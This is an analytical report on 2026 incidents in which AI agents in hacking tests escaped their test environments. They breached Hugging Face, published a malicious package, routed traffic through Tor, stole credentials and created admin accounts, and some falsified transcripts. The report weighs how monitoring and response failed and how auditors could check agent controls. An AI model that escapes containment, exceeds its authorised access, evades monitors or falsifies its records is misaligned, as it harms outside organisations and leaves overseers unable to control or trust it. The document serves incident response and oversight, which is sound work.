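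After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, quotes IANS adviser Jake Williams, who calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI didn't add monitoring to a server it knew agents were exploiting. His criticism is fair, though harshly worded. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the next day OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's direct attempt to connect. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert for either event.

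Hugging Face detected the attack first. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of what followed:

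- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.
- At 15:59, they took control of the machine underneath one of the containers.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the tests.

A shutdown within two and a half hours of the alert would have protected the secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An operator therefore has to keep the monitoring system's credentials out of the agents' reach, or the agents may be able to interfere with the system.

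OpenAI linked the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had seen the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company had recognised the link from its own records.

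OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the incident mainly as a security issue, because agents had compromised another company's platform, and only later traced it to the way its models pursued hard tasks. A wider review of past activity was still under way in late September. By then OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The review had also found agents sending training and test data to outside services.

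### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified its three incidents, the earliest from April. The review covered 141,006 runs but did not find the January incident, which came to light only in the September reassessment.

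The transcripts contained clear warnings, any of which would probably have led a human reader to raise the alarm. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real.

But Anthropic had monitored only some high-risk tests in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. The July review found six harmful runs. If Anthropic had sampled 1% of the runs at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and even a 10% sample would have missed all six about half the time. (These percentages are illustrations, since Anthropic doesn't say how much it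 sampled.)

Anthropic made contact with two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's own security systems, however, removed the malicious package automatically.

Anthropic understood what had happened only after the runs were over. It could still stop new tests and tell those affected, which it did on 27 July, but a live alert might have let it stop the attacks while they were happening.

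### AISI's response within an hour

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's transcript, and it found the malicious code change on GitHub. AISI then stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

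This was by far the best response of the three, but the hour is counted from the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and a diagram in the technical report, described by Willison, shows a 34.5-hour timeline for the most serious attack.

The alert was also partly due to luck. The agent had switched to Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and the unusual traffic triggered the alert. Its earlier visits to GitHub would have looked much like a developer's, so if GitHub hadn't restricted the agent, AISI might have found out considerably later. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring, and that monitoring designed for the test, which it is now introducing, could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

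AISI stopped the agents on the strength of one suspicious transcript, before it understood the whole incident. It then took further hours and days of automated scanning and expert reading to establish that agents in ten runs had misbehaved. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* puts the material reviewed at more than 212,000 messages. OpenAI's responders, by contrast, knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the package server and let the test continue.

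The comparison makes AISI look slightly better than it should, because AISI had 122 runs to deal with and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. A malicious code change to a stranger's project is also harder to explain away than a port sweep.

### What each type of record shows

Each type of record covers some activity and misses other activity:

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
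|---|---|---|
| Network | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent | Usually the contents, and which agent is behind traffic from a shared server |
| Host | Programs started, files changed and rights gained on a machine | Actions on outside systems, and possibly anything an agent does after taking control of the machine |
| Identity | Which account or token made a request, and new accounts or rights | Which agent used a shared credential, and requests that need no login |
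| Action | The agent's tool calls and their results | Effects that the tool doesn't report |
| Reasoning | What the model wrote about its aims, beliefs and doubts | Anything the model didn't write down |

Network records revealed the port sweep and the Tor traffic because both were unusual in themselves. Such records are less useful when an agent works through a permitted service. OpenAI's agents sent their internet requests through the package server, so they would have looked to an outside network monitor like requests from a server that was supposed to fetch things from the internet.

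Host records are better suited to detecting break-ins. When agents took over a virtual machine on 9 July, a sensor on the machine could in principle have detected the change in their rights, and OpenAI is now adding more such sensors. But a sensor like this would have detected little of what the AISI agent did, because that agent did most of its harm through websites and email.

The 19 July alert came from identity records. These records are less useful when agents share a credential, as OpenAI's agents did until early July. They also can't show whether anyone wanted the action. In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway's logs would have shown a valid company token deleting a company volume.

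Action and reasoning records are the easiest to interpret. Anthropic's review relied on transcripts, and AISI's team understood its alert quickly because it could read what the agent had done. But these records aren't fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so operators also need records the agent can't influence. Sincere reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. For example, someone who read only Mythos 5's conclusion that it was in a simulation might have been reassured. A company that rents a model may receive only a summary of its reasoning, or none at all.

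Some activity becomes suspicious only when someone compares several agents. OpenAI found that an agent first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. One file would hardly have justified an investigation, but hundreds of agents writing to the same server would have. IANS therefore recommends collecting logs in one place and comparing behavior across runs.

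### OpenAI's new rules for paging and pausing

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't applied them to the hacking tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

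Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page on-duty staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test if nobody answers, and it eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems.

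An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour between detection and a pause, even if everyone met the limits. That delay would have been short enough on 19 July, when the agents reached the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. It would have been too long in Anthropic's PyPI incident, in which 15 systems installed the package within about an hour, and far too long for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

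The more important change is that responders would have to show that nothing was wrong before letting a test continue. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule should help, provided that staff distinguish a false alert from a real one with a familiar explanation. The port sweep came from a hacking test, but it really happened, so the alert wasn't a false positive.

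Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. As a result, those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic now uses a classifier in its own tests to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier finds either, it automatically blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. This design is better for tests, where a false alarm means little more than repeating a run. It is harder to use for business agents, because ending a task halfway through a database migration could itself cause damage. Anthropic also asks outside testers to tell their monitors which actions are in scope, which should make it easier to distinguish assigned hacking from an attack on an outsider.

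OpenAI also plans alerts for attempts to get around network limits, including failed ones, so a blocked connection like the one on 9 July should trigger an alert. It is adding tripwires (decoys that no legitimate task should touch) and automated probes that regularly test whether controls work.

### The estimate of more than a day's warning

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

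However, OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened. For its retrospective reviews, it improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. It doesn't say how much the deployed system benefited from the same work, and a monitor adjusted to recognise one attack may do worse on a different one.

OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms. A monitor that paged staff every few minutes would have warned them well before the breach, but they would soon have learned to ignore it. Outsiders can't judge the estimate without knowing how many times the same settings would have paged staff across all the other tests running that week. METR didn't check the claim.

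The estimate's main limitation is that it covers only when a page would have gone out, not how people would have responded. The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' warning, far more than the estimate predicts, but the test continued. Whether an extra day would have prevented the breach depends on the new pausing rule, which the estimate doesn't test.

### What an operator can rehearse

An operator can practise much of its incident response before giving an agent real work. IANS recommends running response exercises that include agents pursuing legitimate goals in unintended ways. It also recommends deciding beforehand which behaviour counts as an incident, such as scanning, unauthorised access or attempts to bypass controls.

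A harmless test alert shows whether the first two steps work. For example, someone can make the agent's environment try to connect to an address that the operator controls but the network rules forbid. The attempt should appear in the logs, and an alert should reach the right person with enough detail to identify the agent. Confirming that the network blocked the connection isn't enough, because OpenAI's controls blocked one on 9 July and the agent found another way out.

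The alert has to go to a named person who is available. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, the last at about five on a Sunday morning at its San Francisco headquarters. AISI's came on a Tuesday morning. OpenAI doesn't say that staffing caused any delay, and it had people on call, but a company that tests its alerts only during office hours won't learn how long a response takes at other times. The person on call also needs the authority to stop the agent without first finding a manager. OpenAI is now specifying who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

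The timing of a shutdown should continue until the last copy of the agent has stopped, because the first copy is usually easy to find. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The operator also has to look for accounts and keys that the agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

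Revoking credentials is worth rehearsing because it often has side effects. If several systems share one credential, cancelling it stops all of them. A team that discovers this during an incident may hesitate to cancel it. After revoking a test credential, the operator should confirm that the service refuses it and that the agent can't get another. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but four days later agents were able to get new access tokens, valid for a year, without logging in.

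A drill is less useful for practising judgement, because the people taking part usually know that the alert is a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert, the right people and a largely correct explanation. They would have had less to judge if they had agreed in advance to stop any agent that scanned systems outside its task before investigating it.

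## Official guidance and how an auditor could check that it is followed

Two official documents published in 2026 advise organisations on controlling agents, and both recommend rehearsing the response to an incident. Six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May, before that summer's incidents. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with agents that act outside their instructions. Both documents are voluntary, so an operator that says it follows them needs some other way to prove it.

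### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and for everyone from the designers of an agent to the organisations that run it. They sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its identity. One example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
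- Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up. In the agencies' scenario, a customer-support system checks permissions once at start-up, so an attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can keep using permissions that the system should have checked again.
- Behaviour risks include pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended, deceiving people and obeying planted instructions.
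- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent an answer that the next agent accepts as fact.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a result and nobody can tell which decision caused it.

Real incidents don't fit neatly into these categories. The PocketOS deletion would fit at least three, because it involved excessive privileges, poor configuration and an agent that guessed. The recommendations will be more useful to an auditor than the categories.

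The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, about 60 of them in the parts addressed to vendors and operators. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and operators to keep a register of agents and refuse access to unlisted ones. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether the company needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

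The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They tell operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't say where low risk ends. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which explains at length how to protect "high-impact or privileged actions". Perhaps the agencies expect low-risk tasks to become riskier, or expect companies to ignore the restriction. CISA (2026) left it out of the summary in its bulletin announcing the guidance, and mentioned only that agents shouldn't have broad or unrestricted access. An auditor who applied the restriction literally would probably fail many of the coding agents that developers now use every day.

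The agencies recommend that a person approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress. This is sensible for the first two but could backfire for network egress. A coding agent uses the network constantly, and asking about every connection would produce the kind of repeated prompts that Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved without noticing the danger. It makes more sense to require approval only for connections to destinations that the operator hasn't already allowed.

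For threat modelling, or working out in advance how a system could go wrong, the agencies refer operators to OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications may miss attacks that only affect agents. Their reading list also has OWASP's newer *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, whose entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity. An operator can use such a list to check for types of risk it has overlooked, but not to check whether its own controls work.

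In a separate notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to read the joint guidance. It particularly emphasised the ability to interrupt or halt an agent, review its actions, and reverse them where necessary.

### The ten US practices

The October document is about "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the US government's preferred term, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI agent as a system with at least one generative model and scaffolding that gives it tools. This definition fits an ordinary coding agent, so the document may be relevant to a company even though its name suggests a future machine.

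The ten practices follow the stages of an incident. The two preparation practices are designing technical controls and getting the organisation and its staff ready to respond. The two detection practices are monitoring for unexpected activity and making sure that the monitors work and are secure. The response practices are collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. The only recovery practice is verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, the government and the public.

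Several of the agencies' recommendations address what went wrong in the summer. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible and limits on communication between agents, which would have made OpenAI's message board much harder to sustain. They also recommend mapping the places where agents could leave something behind for later. The recovery practice is aimed at mistakes like OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July while agents could still reach the internet through the package server. The agencies also want organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents, which Hugging Face could have used if it had known whose agents were attacking it.

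The agencies ask organisations to track near-misses as well as incidents. The October definition of a near-miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a bug-fixing agent repeatedly tried to log in to a production database and was refused, that may be a near-miss, although most companies would record it as a case of controls working. The operator should want to know why the agent was trying to log in.

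*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the response stage as collecting evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. The agencies number the two practices in this order, but an operator shouldn't wait to finish the first before starting the second. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets while responders were still investigating an alert. An operator can send logs to a separate system as they are written, so that stopping the agent doesn't destroy evidence.

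It is unclear how far the practices apply to companies that only use agents. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and it states that it "may also apply" to deployers. But in a press release four days after publication, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations using SI to adopt the practices. A company whose agent fixes bugs overnight without supervision is closer to the intended audience than one whose developers watch every session, although the second company would still benefit from most of the technical controls.

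NSA's press release also describes an incident more broadly than the document does, as a significant action with real-world impact outside the user's intent. That would cover an agent that obeyed a planted instruction, which the document excludes. Two companies using different definitions could therefore report different numbers of incidents after identical events. An operator would do better to record incidents that meet either definition and label the cause of each.

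Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The document includes coordination with affected parties, but that depends on the operator noticing the incident and choosing to follow voluntary advice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had detected the intrusion, and they might never have known about it without Anthropic's review.

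NIST's work on the subject is unfinished. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. It also says NIST needs to update its general guidelines on responding to security incidents, which the October practices build on.

### Where the documents agree, and where they are vague

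Both documents recommend least privilege, isolation, explicit limits in the agent's instructions, attacks on the controls by the organisation's own testers, rehearsed incident response, and outside review. CISA and NSA helped write both, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the advice than it would be from independent sources. Still, the incidents between May and October gave the two agencies plenty of reason to change their advice, and they mostly repeated it in more specific terms.

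They differ more in emphasis. The Five Eyes agencies say a great deal about identity, including cryptographic proof of which agent is making a request, while the October document has more on what agents could do to each other and to outsiders. The October document also sets no limit on the kinds of task an agent may do. According to Johnson, it cautions against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Johnson also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is so much data. The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend combining human review with automated analysis. Neither recommendation specifies how much of the review a person should do.

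The guidance is typically vague. The October document calls for a strict allowlist "where possible" and for ways to stop agents "rapidly". The Five Eyes agencies want "regular" security assessments, which could mean every month or every three years. Some vagueness is unavoidable in advice for both a small software company and a defence ministry, but it makes compliance easy to claim. The October document also calls on organisations to establish severity scores for incidents, but then lists these scores as an area for future work, so for now each operator has to write its own scale and nobody can compare the results.

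The October document is in one respect easier for an auditor to use, because it links many of its recommendations to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used general list of security outcomes. For example, its advice on least privilege refers to the entry on access permissions. An auditor who already assesses a company against the framework can therefore extend that work to agents.

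### What four kinds of evidence prove

An auditor can ask for a written policy, a configuration, a log or an observed test.

A written policy proves that the organisation made a decision, and usually who made it and when, but not that anyone carried it out. The policy is still worth reading first, because an auditor can't recognise a deviation without knowing what the organisation intended. In Anthropic's tests at Irregular, a clear written assignment of responsibility wouldn't have closed the internet connection, but someone would have known it was their job to check.

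A configuration shows how a system was set up when someone captured the settings. It is more direct evidence of a control than a policy is, but a setting doesn't always take effect. For example, if Claude Code's sandbox fails to start, commands may run without it even though the settings file still lists it as enabled. Settings also change, sometimes through a routine software update, so a screenshot from March is weak evidence of the settings in September.

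A log proves that a system recorded an event. Logs can cover months of ordinary work, which makes them the best evidence that people use a control. But an empty log could mean either that nothing happened or that logging was off. Entries can also mislead. If a log kept only the status codes of requests to Railway, an auditor couldn't tell a deletion that Railway refused from one it carried out. The auditor should also find out who can edit the log, because METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined.

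In an observed test, the auditor watches someone attempt a forbidden action and sees whether the control stops it. This is the most direct evidence that a control works, but it covers only the route tested, with the configuration in use that day. An auditor who had watched OpenAI's controls block a direct connection on 9 July would have approved the network, even though the route through the package server was open.

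How many times to repeat a test depends on what is being tested. A firewall rule should work the same way every time, so one blocked connection is good evidence about that route. A model's behaviour varies from run to run. If an agent ignores planted instructions in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, and even this assumes that the trials resemble real attacks. Automatic reviewers and AI monitors also vary from run to run, so an auditor learns very little from seeing one of them catch a single bad command.

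Comparing different kinds of evidence can reveal problems that none of them would show alone. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to approve every deletion in a database, and the agent's settings include that rule. The database log shows 40 deletions last month, but the harness recorded only 31 approvals. Either the agent has another way to delete data or the rule doesn't always apply, as can happen with Claude Code's ask rules.

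### Auditing a bug-fixing agent

The example in this table is a company's agent that fixes bugs. It reads a bug report, copies the code from a repository, downloads packages from an internal server, runs tests against a staging database, and then proposes a change to the code. The recommendations come from the two official documents, and the other columns apply them to this agent.

| Practice | Published recommendation | Evidence to request | What would count as failure |
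|---|---|---|---|
| Permission scoping | Australian Signals Directorate and partners: limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed | The agent's rights in the repository and database, and an observed attempt to exceed them | The agent can change another project, or its database account also works in production |
| Egress limits | NIST, NSA and CISA: use a strict allowlist where possible and send required traffic through a monitored gateway | Network rules for both the agent and the package server, gateway logs, and an observed connection attempt from each | A forbidden connection succeeds by either route, or the gateway has no record of the attempt |
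| Credential handling | Australian Signals Directorate and partners: replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete | A list of credentials with owners and expiry times, and an observed attempt to use one after the job | The old credential still works, or the agent can read one that belongs to a person |
| Sandbox escape testing | NIST, NSA and CISA: have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment | A test report that names the model, harness and sandbox settings, with a record of repairs | Nobody has tested the current combination, or a known escape has no fix |
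| Monitoring | NIST, NSA and CISA: run drills for detection and response | Alert logs, permissions on those logs, and timings from a recent drill | No alert reaches a person, the agent can alter the log, or a copy keeps running after the shutdown |

Before starting on the table, the auditor should check whether the task is low-risk and non-sensitive, as the Five Eyes agencies require. Fixing bugs against a staging database may not qualify, because companies often fill staging databases with copies of real customer records to make tests more realistic. In that case, the agent is handling sensitive data.

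Access to the repository could also let the agent do more than its listed permissions allow. Many companies deploy new code automatically once it reaches the main branch, so an agent that can approve its own changes can alter the live product without any production credentials. The auditor therefore has to trace what happens after the agent finishes. The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, which here would mean approving the change before it is merged. As evidence, the auditor would need to see a rule on the code-hosting site that rejects changes without that approval, because an instruction in the agent's prompt wouldn't enforce the requirement.

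An auditor checking egress should spend most of that time on the package server. OpenAI's design would probably have looked good in a conventional review. Under the October practices, operators should map unauthorised communication across internal and external systems, so the auditor should ask which outside addresses the server can contact and whether one agent can leave files there for another. If the company answers that the server only fetches packages, the auditor still needs to see the firewall rules, because that answer only describes the server's intended use.

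For credentials, the Five Eyes agencies recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with those actually running. This takes little effort and can reveal a forgotten agent that still has access. The auditor also has to look for credentials that nobody meant to give the agent, such as the token left in a project file at PocketOS. Standards for agents' identities are less settled than those for passwords, as the questions in NIST's February concept paper showed.

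Sandbox tests are least suited to an annual audit, because even an accurate report may describe a model that the company stopped using months ago. The Five Eyes agencies don't say which changes require a new test. Neither document gives much detail about the sandbox itself, so NVIDIA's three mandatory controls would be more useful to an auditor who wants specific settings to check.

The monitoring row needs to give the time it took to stop every copy of the agent in a shutdown drill. The auditor can then compare that time with how quickly the agent could do serious damage. Twenty minutes might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a bad code change awaiting review, but it is too slow to stop a database deletion that takes nine seconds.

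Failures in the five rows aren't equally serious, so a total score would be misleading. If the staging database contains only invented data, excessive rights over it might lose the company an afternoon of work. But if its credential also works in production, the company could lose its customer records even if the other four rows all pass.

### Who does the audit, and what existing schemes cover

Both documents recommend outside reviewers, but people disagree about who they should be. Johnson reports complaints that the leading AI companies rely too much on a few obscure nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. The nonprofits and research groups have experience that most security firms lack, particularly in working out why a model did something. But an ordinary operator mostly needs the expertise of a security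 firm. Four of the five rows in the table concern permissions, networks, credentials and alerts, which security firms have examined for decades, and the fifth depends partly on familiar weaknesses in containers.

The best-known scheme is SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which auditors typically judge by inspecting samples of records. The company selects and pays the auditor, and it normally shows the full report only to customers and partners who agree to keep it confidential.

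SOC 2 wasn't designed for agents, though its general criteria on access and monitoring can cover them. The company being audited writes the description of the system that the auditor examines. If that description mentions the product but not the agent that writes its code, the report can be accurate but contain no information about the agent, so a customer should read the description before the auditor's opinion.

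The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced the AIUC-1 standard specifically for agents in 2025. The 2025 version covered security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society, and it combined a yearly certificate with technical tests at least every quarter. Quarterly testing suits agents better than an annual review, although a company can change models several times in a quarter. The link with insurance might encourage rigour, since an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes an expensive accident, but the certified company is still the paying customer. A certificate held by the vendor of a bug-fixing agent wouldn't cover the repository, package server and database that the operator connects to it.

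A NIST control overlay selects and adapts entries from NIST's large catalogue of security controls for a particular use. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI systems, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay could give auditors a more precise list than the October practices do. It isn't a certification scheme, so its users have to decide separately who pays for the audit, how often to repeat it and what to publish.

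Audited companies normally pay their auditors, in accounting as well as security. This doesn't make a report worthless, but it gives the auditor a reason to accept a narrow scope or a generous reading of "regular". One remedy is to disclose which model the auditor tested, from which machines, how many times and with what failures, so that readers can judge the scope without trusting the auditor's conclusion. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this, because details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but that reason becomes much weaker after the repair.

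### What a court may be asked to decide

Voluntary guidance can still matter if an incident ends in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation raises questions familiar to auditors about what OpenAI could have known beforehand and what it should have done about it.

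The published record helps the state most on the first question. OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and on 27 June its responders worked out that agents were misusing the package server. Logs that are good audit evidence can therefore also show that an organisation had a warning. The logs are still worth keeping, because without them OpenAI might never have traced the attack or warned the other companies its agents had affected.

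The second question is harder because there was no binding standard for agents by which to judge OpenAI. The state could point to the Five Eyes guidance, which the agencies published more than two months before the attack and which recommended isolation, monitoring and rehearsed incident response. The October practices came too late to show what a careful company would have known in July. OpenAI could reply that the earlier guidance was voluntary, general and aimed largely at ordinary deployments, and that the agencies wrote that it shouldn't be regarded as legal advice.

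OpenAI explained its position on the incident before California sued. It originally described the test environment as highly isolated, and the agents did escape through previously unknown flaws in the package server. It has argued that the test deliberately left out safeguards that protect its commercial products, and that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The last point could help OpenAI with customers more than in this case. If the safeguards would have worked, a court may ask why OpenAI switched them off without putting anything equally strong in their place.

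An ordinary operator's case would differ because several companies would probably share the blame. At PocketOS, for example, the operator left the token in a file, the hosting company let the token delete everything, and the model guessed. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. Such policies help inside one company, but an operator needs a contract to settle disputes with its vendors. NIST hasn't finished clarifying who is responsible for what, and courts may decide the question before it does.

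### Whether audits reward paperwork

The usual objection to checklists is that they reward companies for producing documents. An operator could document compliance with most of the more than 100 recommendations while still leaving a production token where the agent can read it.

Ordinary cybersecurity provides some evidence for this. In 2026, CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, argues that almost every control that failed at the first organisation would pass an ordinary audit. That organisation had several monitoring teams and multiple intrusion-detection products, it collected logs, and its alerts fired. The second organisation also had serious weaknesses but fared better because of its detections. ExecutiveGov reports CISA's view that processes, communication and organisational structure matter as much as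 tools. The argument about audits is the website's own judgement, and neither attack involved agents. But the first organisation's case closely resembles what happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when the alert fired and the test continued.

Requiring observed tests would make it harder for a company to pass an audit with documents alone. If the auditor asks to see an expired credential refused, the company can pass only if its system refuses it. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that checklists and response plans aren't enough and that agencies need realistic exercises to expose their blind spots.

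Tests can also become a formality. If an auditor runs the same five tests every year and announces them beforehand, a company can prepare for those five and neglect everything else. Auditors can vary the timing and the routes they try, within limits agreed with the operator. But thorough tests cost more than reading documents, and the company being audited usually pays.

Agents are also hard to audit because they may behave better when they detect an evaluation. The Five Eyes agencies say the limits of current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". That seems right about the model's behaviour but too pessimistic about the rest of the system, because a firewall or a database that refuses expired passwords works the same way whether or not it is being tested. An auditor with limited time should test those controls first, and treat the model's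 good behaviour as extra protection that may not last.
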